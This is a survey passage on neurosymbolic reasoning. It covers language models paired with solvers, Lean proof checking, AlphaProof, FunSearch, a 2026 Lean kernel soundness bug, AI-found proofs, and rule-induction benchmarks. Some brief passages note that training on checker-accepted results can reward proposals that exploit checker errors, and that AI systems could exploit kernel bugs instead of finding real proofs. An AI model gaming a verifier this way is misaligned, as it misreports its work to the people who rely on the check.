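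Some mistranslations do leave a trace. If the formulas contradict each other, a prover can prove both a statement and its opposite, so it is worth trying to prove both. Otherwise, someone has to compare the formulas with the text, and even people get this wrong. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, discuss a word problem that two language models consistently failed. Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as many corns. He buys 60 more cannoli, and 40 fewer corns than "the number of cannolis". The total depends on which number that phrase refers to:

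- The 60 he bought: 20 new corns, 200 items in total
- The 100 he now has: 60 new corns, 240 in total
- The 40 he started with: no new corns, 180 in total

The answer key gives 200, and both models answered 240. Sadhu and colleagues write that the intended reading was the original 40, but that reading gives 180. A calculator would compute any of the three sums correctly.

The rate of such errors depends heavily on the language of the input text. On CLEVR, where templates generate the questions, fewer than one program in a thousand was wrong, but we can't assume the same rate for contracts or medical notes.

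**Missing premises.** A prover uses only the premises it receives, which often leave out common knowledge. Some solvers make the *closed-world assumption*, treating anything they can't derive as false, so a missing rule about grandmasters would produce the answer "no" instead of "unknown". The language model can add the missing rule, but it may also add a false one.

Logic benchmarks tend to understate this problem because they usually state every premise. VeriLogic includes only problems whose translations Lean accepted, and those with the answer "true" or "false" also had to pass a proof check. This filtering removes problems that depend on unstated knowledge, along with any others that were hard to translate.

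### Reasoning models without a solver

Belle and Marcus recommend such pipelines partly because language models struggle with reasoning and planning, and they cite a 2022 study as evidence. Since that study, developers have trained language models to reason step by step by rewarding correct answers, which has greatly reduced the solver's advantage in accuracy.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang tested this on ProverQA, a set of synthetic logic problems, using a model with only 7 billion parameters. They left out problems with the answer "uncertain", so guessing would give about 50%. On the hard problems, the model scored 46.0% before training. After training that rewarded only the final answer and its format, it scored 91.3% without a solver.

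The reasoning was much worse than the answers. A larger language model, used as a judge, found both a correct answer and valid reasoning in only 22.0% of cases. The judge can make mistakes, but the gap is too large for them alone to explain. This may not matter to someone who needs only the answer, but anyone who wants to check *why* a claim is true can't rely on such a model's explanation. A prover's derivation, by contrast, is valid for the formulas it was given.

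These problems came with a formal version of the premises, so the model did not have to translate them. The test therefore compares only how well the approaches reason and doesn't show which one handles ambiguous text better.

### The prover as a teacher

A prover can also help during training. In PRoSFI, the method that Chen, Zhou and Zhang propose, the model writes its reasoning as a list of small steps. Each step states a conclusion in formal language, the logical rule used and the earlier steps it depends on. A prover checks every step, and the reward depends on the result:

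- 1.0 if the answer is correct and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is correct but a step fails
- 0.1 if only the format is correct
- 0 otherwise

| Training reward | Correct answers, hard problems | Correct and validly reasoned | Correct answers, extra-hard problems | Correct and validly reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Answer and checked steps | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

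Accuracy barely changed on the hard problems, but the share with valid reasoning more than tripled. Small steps were important because, when the researchers asked the same model for complete Lean proofs, only 13.8% of its outputs on the hard problems earned the full reward, too few for it to learn much.

VeriLogic gives more targeted feedback. For each problem, the model writes one argument that the statement is true, one that it is false and one that the premises don't settle it. It also writes Lean proofs for the first two, and then chooses an answer. The training program samples several responses and compares each one's reward with the group average. For a token *t* in one of the three arguments, the training signal is

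*A*(*t*) = *A*(whole response) + λ · *A*(that argument)

where each *A* measures how far the reward lies above or below average, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A model that reaches the right answer but writes a faulty proof can therefore receive a positive signal for the response and a negative one for the argument containing that proof.

The VeriLogic researchers added the parts of the system separately to Qwen3-8B, an open model, and tested it on 1,700 problems from six benchmarks:

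| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Problems in ordinary language | 80.7% |
| Problems translated into Lean | 90.0% |
| Translated, then trained with random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translated, then trained with rewards for answers and format | 92.7% |
| Translated, then trained with separate feedback on each argument | 93.7% |
| Full system, which also repairs failed proofs when answering | 96.5% |

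More than half of the total gain came from the translation, before any training. AI tools had prepared these translations in advance, and the researchers had filtered them, so a user with a new problem could not count on the same help.

Random rewards, which carried no information, produced almost as much improvement as rewards for correct answers, a difference of about 13 problems out of 1,700. Much of the gain from ordinary training therefore can't be due to the model learning which answers were right. The separate feedback did carry information, because accuracy fell to 72.8% when the researchers swapped the signals for the "true" and "false" arguments. But it added only one percentage point over ordinary training, less than repairing proofs with Lean's error messages did.

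### Sending simple questions straight to a solver

A language model uses a lot of computation to add two numbers. Sadhu and colleagues built a router that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. It recognizes structured questions and sends them directly to solvers, with arithmetic going to a calculator, equations to an algebra program and logic questions to a rule engine. Only word problems go to the language model, Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

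The router first replaces each word or symbol with one of 12 types. "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes *command, number, operator, number*. A finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input, then accepts or rejects the sequence. There is one automaton for each kind of question, and a classic algorithm called L\* learns each one by repeating two kinds of query:

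1. Does this sequence belong to the category? The language model answers for real questions, and a simple feature-based rule answers for artificial sequences.
2. Is the current automaton right? The program tests it on 40 labelled questions and returns any counterexample.

Sorting a new question takes less than 0.05 milliseconds. Sadhu and colleagues compared the router with several agents that used the same language model, on 100 new questions, 25 of each kind. "Program-of-thought" has the model write Python for every question, while the tool-calling agent can choose among the router's solvers. The token limit in the table applies to the model's reasoning on word problems:

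| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, 512 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98.3% | 141 mWh |
| Router, 30 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% | 33 mWh |
| Program-of-thought | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% | 95 mWh |
| Tool-calling agent | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% | 75 mWh |

The tool-calling agent shows that access to a solver isn't enough. It often failed to call the logic engine, and it wrote malformed calls to the algebra program. The router avoids both problems on these questions because the choice doesn't depend on the language model.

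The router's 26-point lead over program-of-thought is less general than it looks, because about 21 of those points come from logic questions. The small model had trouble turning the English rules in these questions into Python, while the router's logic engine used a parser that its developers wrote for the dataset's regular sentences, such as "All cats are animals". The accurate version of the router also uses about 1.5 times as much energy as program-of-thought. The paper's claim that the router is 8.8 times faster applies to the 30-token version, which solved only 12% of word problems.

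The test also didn't show that the router needed to learn anything. The developers' earlier hand-written rules and a simple feature-based classifier sorted all 100 questions correctly too. The four kinds of question came from separate collections with very different wording, which made them easy to tell apart. Real users phrase things less predictably, and Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that unusual wording could mislead the router. If a solver can't parse a misrouted question, the system falls back on the language model. But if the solver finds an expression it can evaluate, it may return an exact result that doesn't answer the user's question.

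## Neural search checked by a proof assistant or evaluator

A solver runs whatever formula a language model writes, so if the model mistranslates the problem, the error can go unnoticed. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by settling on the formal statement first and asking the network only for a proof or for an object with the required properties. A program then checks each candidate exactly, regardless of how the network found it.

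### Proposing and checking

These systems repeat three steps:

1. A network proposes a step, a construction or a program.
2. An exact checker accepts or rejects it.
3. Accepted results become starting points for new proposals, and in some systems the network also trains on them.

The search can succeed even if the network is wrong nearly all the time, because wrong proposals only waste computing time. If one proposal in a thousand is correct and the attempts are independent, the probability that 5,000 attempts include a correct one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it tried.

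The checker, however, must make almost no mistakes. Suppose it accepts every correct proposal and one in every 10,000 wrong ones. If one proposal in a thousand is correct, about 9% of the accepted ones are wrong. On a harder problem, where only one proposal in a million is correct, 99% are wrong. Training on accepted results can make this worse, because it also rewards proposals that exploit the checker's errors.

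### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a deduction engine. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry to a diagram until it can derive nothing new. This often isn't enough, because the proof needs a point that the problem doesn't mention.

Take a triangle with *AB* = *AC*, where the task is to prove that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal:

1. The engine derives what it can from the three points and doesn't reach the goal.
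2. The language model proposes a new point *D*, the midpoint of *BC*.
3. The engine finds that triangles *ABD* and *ACD* have three equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal.

If the model had proposed a useless point, the engine would have derived more true facts without reaching the goal.

Trinh and colleagues, who published the system in Nature in January 2024, trained the language model without human proofs. They generated random diagrams, let the engine derive consequences, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. When a proof used a point that the theorem's statement didn't need, that point became an example of a helpful construction. About 100,000 processors ran for 72 hours and produced 100 million theorems with proofs, 9 million of which used extra points.

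On 30 Olympiad problems, AlphaGeometry's deduction engine alone solved 14. Hand-written rules for adding points to the diagram raised that to 18, and the language model raised it to 25, close to the average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Belle and Marcus note that its language model was trained on far more synthetic data than its predecessor's.

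### What Lean checks

For mathematics in general, the most popular checker is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, starts with a theorem stating that 2 equals 2. With its proof filled in, it reads:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof after it. Here `rfl` proves the statement because both sides are the same. Writing `sorry` instead would close any goal without proving it, but the gap would show up when Lean lists the axioms the theorem depends on.

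Longer proofs consist of commands called *tactics*, each of which turns the current goal into simpler ones. Suppose *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, and the goal is to show that *a* + *b* is even, meaning that it equals 2*j* for some whole number *j*. Choosing *j* = *k* + *m* leaves the goal 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which an algebra tactic can prove. Choosing *j* = *km* is also a legal step, but it leaves a goal that is false in general. Lean guarantees that a finished proof is valid but doesn't indicate which legal step leads to one, so a neural network can help choose the step.

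Tactics don't have to be trustworthy, because a small component of Lean, the *kernel*, must check every proof before Lean accepts it (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to choose tactics by reinforcement learning. Its network takes the current goal as input, suggests tactics and estimates how close each resulting goal is to a finished proof. A tree search tries the promising tactics in Lean, and the network then trains on the proofs that succeed.

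Training AlphaProof takes a huge number of practice problems, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and even the mistranslated ones gave it practice. For especially hard problems, the system also generates variants and trains on those before trying the original again.

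People translated the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand because a mistranslation would have mattered. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days of computation, while contestants have nine hours in total. According to the Lean project's timeline, the Nature paper on this work was published in November 2025.

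### Programs with a score

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, searches for programs instead of proofs. A language model rewrites a program, and an evaluator runs the new version and scores it. High-scoring programs go into the prompt for the next round. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the system improves only through the examples in its prompt.

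One of its tasks was the *cap set* problem, which asks for the largest set of points with no three on a line. In two dimensions, each point has two coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and sums wrap around at 3. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their coordinates add up to (0, 0). The set (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) contains no line, because none of the four possible groups of three points adds up to (0, 0).

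FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the evaluator can confirm that no three points lie on a line by checking about 131,000 pairs. This proves that a cap set of 512 exists, but not that 513 is impossible. In two dimensions, trying all 126 sets of five points would show that four is the maximum, but in eight dimensions there are far too many sets to try.

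AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, applies the same idea to larger programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, whereas applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Expanding the new method's formulas and comparing them with the definition of the product shows that it works for all such matrices, so the evaluator's check amounts to a proof.

Other scores establish much less. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A simulator scored the candidate rules on past workloads, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a rule will work well on future ones. Similarly, a rule that fits every example in a data set may fail on new examples.

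Scoring candidate algorithms also cannot show that no better one exists. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. The school method gives an exponent of 3, and Strassen's gives about 2.81. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm with an exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4. On November 24, it released a proof that no algorithm can do better. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the proof more shocking than the algorithm. He had never expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

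### A false proof that passed

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about a simple procedure on whole numbers. He had produced the proof with AI assistance. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another language, accepted it.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a missing check in Lean's kernel. Nanoda, an independent kernel, made that check but had an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, but Kumar used a version from before the fix. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more skeptical and knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's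 own kernel had missed.

Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report and have since added more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that compiler bugs could still affect con-leche, so there is also a version in Rust.

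AI systems could learn to exploit such bugs instead of finding real proofs. Breitner writes that he hasn't seen an AI agent try this without being explicitly told to.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every complex number *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Here ζ is the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, published 16 months before the proof appeared.

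On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. According to his announcement, he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and identified where the analogy should hold. Claude then did much of the technical work and "far outpaced" him near the end. For example, it worked out that a central construction should be repeated √*X* times for a sum of length *X*. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the Lean code. At the time, he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics himself.

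The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- The formal statement is correct. It is Mathlib's own, which experts had already vetted.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves that exact statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several kernels, including con-leche, accept the proof. They checked an exported copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files.

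Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files himself and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Claude took weeks to find the proof, but nanoda checked the exported version in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

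On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The theorem statements are identical, so nobody had to judge their meaning again. All six kernels in Rubinstein's test accepted the shorter version. A checker makes rewriting on this scale fairly safe, because an edit that breaks the proof will fail the check.

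People still have to figure out why the proof works. Rubinstein's draft explanation, written with AI help, is 265 pages long and depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

### VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of another long-standing conjecture. It concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), they are:

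- determinant: *ad* − *bc*
- permanent: *ad* + *bc*

For a matrix of any size, the permanent is given by the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. An efficient method computes the determinant using only additions and multiplications, where "efficient" means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the matrix size *n*. In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such method exists for the permanent.

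Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of

2^(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant *c* > 0

With base-2 logarithms, a fixed power *n*ᵏ equals 2^(*k* · log *n*). Since (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log *n*, no fixed power of *n* is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the number actually needed could be much higher than either bound.

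If the conjecture had been false, an evaluator could have confirmed a fast method, but testing methods one at a time could not have proved the conjecture because there are infinitely many. Both proofs instead use diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list, and both come with Lean versions. They don't settle P versus NP, because ordinary computation may be more powerful than addition and multiplication alone.

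### Gold medals in plain language

Results from the 2025 Olympiad are strong evidence that a network can find difficult proofs without a formal engine. An experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points and reaching gold-medal level. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and people graded the proofs. The systems that reached silver-medal level a year earlier needed people to translate the problems into formal language and took up to three days.

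Harmonic's Aristotle, which uses Lean, also solved five problems that year, so a gold-medal result was possible with or without Lean. More recent results also favour general models. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describe AI as "remarkably good" at both formal and informal proofs. Torres (2026) cites a Quanta report in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

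A formal checker is still valuable once the proof exists, because nobody can referee 250,000 pages the way graders read an Olympiad solution. Even for the October papers, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that apparently no human had understood more or less any of the proofs. OpenAI later retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code because of a sign error. In November, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction. This difference is partly a selection effect, since a proof with a serious error is unlikely to get a certificate, but the checker's purpose is to filter out such proofs.

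The main objection to formal proof used to be the labour. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's system took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A model can now search in ordinary language and have the result formalized afterwards. Some fields are still hard to formalize, though. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of showing that a simple combination of fast computations is itself fast, which is very complicated to formalize even though the step is so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of his written proof.

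### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

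That error would come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. A more dangerous one makes the statement true but too easy. Suppose somebody writes that for all positive *a*, *b* and *c*, there is *some* *n* of at least 3 with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This looks similar but has a very short proof. If *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³, then *c* is larger than both *a* and *b*, so

*c*⁴ = *c* · *a*³ + *c* · *b*³ > *a*⁴ + *b*⁴

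and *n* = 4 works. If not, *n* = 3 works. Every kernel would accept the proof, and Fermat's Last Theorem would be no closer.

A Lean expert can usually spot such a mistake in a short statement, but a statement also depends on its definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. In November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right, presumably because a random mistake would probably have made the theorem false.

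Sometimes the formal theorem isn't meant to be the paper's main result. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

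## Finding an exact rule from examples: what the tests show

Once mathematicians have agreed on a formal statement, a proof that Lean accepts settles it. A rule inferred from examples has no formal statement to be checked against, so a verifier can only compare it with the examples, which are usually a small part of the cases the rule has to cover.

Suppose someone has even numbers in mind, and labels 2, 4 and 8 "yes" and 3, 5 and 9 "no". Compare three hypotheses:

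- "The number is 2 or 4" is right on five of the six examples.
- "The number is a power of 2" is right on all six, but wrong about 6.
- "The number is even" is right on every whole number.

A hypothesis is *train-valid* if it agrees with every example the learner received. Both "power of 2" and "even" are train-valid, but only "even" is exact. Nobody can test every number, so researchers hold back some cases from the learner and call a hypothesis *holdout-exact* if it gets all of those right too. If 6 is among them, "power of 2" fails. A holdout-exact hypothesis can still be wrong about an untested input, but this becomes less likely as the held-back cases grow in number and variety.

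### Why nearly right symbols are not enough

Small error rates compound over a long formula, just as they do when a network reads a 100-digit number. If a model gets each symbol right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a formula of 17 symbols is right with probability 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84, but one of 100 symbols only with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. (The independence is a simplification, since a language model chooses each symbol in light of the earlier ones.)

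As in proof search, repeated sampling with a verifier can make up for a low success rate. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 60 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

But the verifier selects formulas that fit the examples, and some of those are wrong. Suppose 5% of attempts give the intended rule and another 15% give a wrong rule that also fits. Sixty attempts then produce about three right formulas and nine wrong ones, and all twelve pass. Choosing among them at random gives the intended rule a quarter of the time.

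### INDUCTION: one formula for several small worlds

*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) measures this gap with artificial problems. In the main version, each problem contains 4 to 10 "worlds" of 5 to 12 objects. Objects can have properties P and Q, and relations R and S can link them. The solver is told which objects belong to an unknown concept and must write one logical formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world. A single misclassified object counts as failure.

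The letters have no meaning, but it helps to read P(y) as "y is a pianist" and S(x, y) as "x follows y". In the formula ∃y (S(x, y) ∧ P(y)), ∃y means "there is a y such that" and ∧ means "and", so the formula is true of everyone who follows a pianist.

Batzoglou's generator is designed to produce informative examples. It starts with an intended formula and about 1,500 rival formulas, and accepts a new random world only if it rules out at least one remaining rival. It also discards problems that can be solved by a single property, by part of the intended formula, or by any formula without "every" or "some". More than one formula can still fit the finished problem.

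On the 375 problems of this version, Grok 4 found a train-valid formula for 50.7%, GPT-5.2 for 43.7% and GPT-5.4 for 43.5%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 96% on the simplest problems to 8% on the hardest. A common mistake was to replace "every" with "some". For example, if R means "employs", a model might write "x employs a pianist" when the rule is "everyone x employs follows a pianist".

Batzoglou generated five new worlds for each problem to see which formulas captured the intended rule. How well the formulas did depended heavily on their length, measured in syntax-tree nodes (very roughly, symbols). GPT-5.4's train-valid formulas matched 92.6% of the new worlds when they were at most one node longer than the intended formula, and 24.8% when they were longer than that.

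Because long formulas could be more common on hard problems, Batzoglou compared different models' formulas for the same problem, leaving out exact copies of the intended formula. Compact formulas still matched 86.9% of the new worlds, while bloated ones matched 12.5%.

### Hypothesis Frontier: repairing a wrong formula

A wrong formula may contain most of the right idea. Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, describes a system that keeps the best formula so far and builds on it:

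1. A language model receives the worlds and labels and proposes a formula.
2. A program evaluates the formula on every object and lists the objects it wrongly includes or leaves out.
3. If there are errors, a repair program edits the formula. It may delete or relax a condition, add "and *r*" to exclude some objects, or add "or *e*" to include more. It keeps an edit that reduces the number of errors, or one that leaves the number unchanged and makes the formula simpler.
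4. If there are no errors, a simplifier shortens the formula without changing any prediction on the training worlds.
5. The best formula so far goes into the next prompt, together with its remaining errors. The model gets at most six calls.

One run with Grok 4.3 went as follows:

| Source | Formula | Wrongly included | Wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, first call | ∃y (S(x, y) ∧ P(y)) | 7 | 10 |
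| Repair program | ∃y (S(x, y) ∧ ∃z (S(y, z) ∧ P(z))) | 0 | 3 |
| Model, second call | ∃y (S(x, y) ∧ ∃z (S(y, z) ∧ (P(z) ∨ Q(z)))) | 0 | 0 |

If Q means "is a violinist", the model's first rule reads "x follows a pianist". The repair program changed this to "x follows someone who follows a pianist", and the model then added "or a violinist".

Batzoglou compared this loop with simply repeating the original prompt up to six times and keeping the best answer. The table shows results on 64 deliberately hard tasks:

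| Model | Train-valid, first try | Train-valid, repetition | Train-valid, repair loop | Holdout-exact, repetition | Holdout-exact, repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.8% | 78.1% | 89.1% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 37.5% | 56.2% | 81.2% | 28.1% | 32.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.2% | 37.5% | 51.6% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.9% | 28.1% | 18.8% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4% | 25.0% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
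| Kimi K2.7 Code | 7.8% | 18.8% | 34.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |

The repair loop raised GPT-5.6 Sol's train-valid answers from 50 to 57 of the 64 tasks, but its holdout-exact answers only from 19 to 21. Well over half of its train-valid formulas therefore failed on a new world. With Grok 4.5, the loop found more train-valid formulas than repetition did, but fewer holdout-exact ones.

Repeated attempts also helped less than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 57.8% chance of solving any task on any try, six tries would solve 99.4% of the tasks. They solved 78.1%, because some tasks are much harder for the model than others and it tends to fail them repeatedly.

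The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repair program, because the model never saw its errors in the repetition runs. Part of the gain could come simply from showing the model its errors. Repairs reduced the number of errors in 83% to 98% of the wrong formulas, depending on the model, but immediately fixed only 1% to 8% of them.

### What a formula's length reveals

GPT-5.6 Sol's train-valid formulas from the repair loop averaged 256 nodes before the final simplification and 197 after it, compared with 17 for the last formula in the Grok 4.3 example. A very long formula can fit the examples by memorizing them, treating each world as a special case. For instance, if only one world contains an object that is both P and Q, the formula can test for such an object and then apply a condition that works only in that world.

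Length almost perfectly separated the formulas that were holdout-exact from those that weren't. On the hard tasks, all 85 formulas no longer than the intended one were holdout-exact, compared with fewer than 2% of the 115 that were more than 25 nodes longer. This is partly because the benchmark's generator had already ruled out many short competing formulas.

Shortening a formula can occasionally recover the rule. In an extreme case, the simplifier reduced a formula from 762 nodes to 16 without changing any prediction on the training worlds. The short version was right in all five new worlds, and the long one in none. But across all runs on a broader set of 300 tasks, shortening 461 of 1,330 formulas raised the share of holdout-exact answers only from 30.4% to 33.6%. When two formulas for the same task were both longer than the intended one, the shorter was not reliably better.

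A user doesn't know how long the intended rule is, so these results don't provide a cut-off. They do suggest treating a 200-node answer with suspicion, even if it fits every example.

### Solvers with and without the right templates

Batzoglou also tested two searches that use the solver Z3 and no language model. The general search tries formulas with up to two quantifiers (each meaning "every" or "some"), followed by a limited combination of conditions. The specialised search first tries a few templates, which include these patterns:

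- Every object linked to x is itself linked to an object of some kind.
- Some object of a given kind meets a condition that involves all objects of another kind.
- x is linked to an object that is linked to another object of some kind.

Z3 only has to fill in the properties and relations. If no template works, the search continues with more general formulas. Each search had 30 minutes per task. On the set of 300 tasks, the results were:

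| System | Train-valid | Holdout-exact |
|---|---|---|
| General Z3 search | 41.3% | 14.0% |
| Specialised Z3 search | 59.7% | 54.3% |
| Repair loop, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.3% | 35.7% |
| Repair loop, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3% | 45.3% |
| Specialised Z3 search, then repair loop (average of the two models) | 77.8% | 61.8% |

The specialised search fitted the training examples in fewer tasks than the repair loop, but it found the intended rule more often. About 91% of its formulas that fitted the training examples were also exactly correct on the held-out examples, compared with 34% for the general search.

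The templates probably explain most of the difference between the two searches, which used the same solver and time limit. Batzoglou drew the intended formulas from a library of about 200 patterns, and *INDUCTION* attributes the specialised search's advantage to templates that cover the dominant families in that library. No experiment removed only the templates, so their exact contribution is unknown, but a solver would clearly not reach 54.3% on rules of unknown shape. On the 64 hard tasks, the specialised search fell to 28.1% train-valid and 25.0% holdout-exact. Its 16 holdout-exact formulas were still not far behind the 21 from GPT-5.6 Sol with the repair loop.

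A language model can supply the templates when nobody knows the form of the rule. In ILP-CoT, the system presented in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model describes some images as logical facts and suggests rules. The system keeps only the structure of each suggestion. If the model wrongly suggests "dogs are blue", the system keeps "? are ?", which the symbolic learner Metagol may complete as "cats are yellow".

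In the CLEVR-Hans test, a system must classify pictures by hidden rules such as "contains a grey sphere and a red cube". The small model Qwen-7B was 51.6% accurate when it classified the pictures directly and 81.9% accurate with ILP-CoT. Replacing Metagol with Popper, which restricts the search less specifically, lowered accuracy to 46.7%, and the symbolic learner ILASP didn't finish within five minutes. These figures measure classification accuracy, so they don't show how often the system found the exact rule.

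### SLR-Bench: rules about trains

In *SLR*, Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) generated 19,000 problems about trains at 20 levels of difficulty. Each train goes east or west and has cars with properties such as colour and length. The model must write a Prolog rule that distinguishes the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. Higher levels have more trains, more properties and longer rules, some of which use arithmetic or recursion. A program runs the rule and checks whether it accepts every eastbound train and no westbound one.

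The test set has 50 problems per level. The table shows the share solved in one attempt:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 90% | 72% | 46% |
| o3 | 99% | 93% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 70% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, trained on SLR-Bench | 96% | 54% | 18% | 5% |

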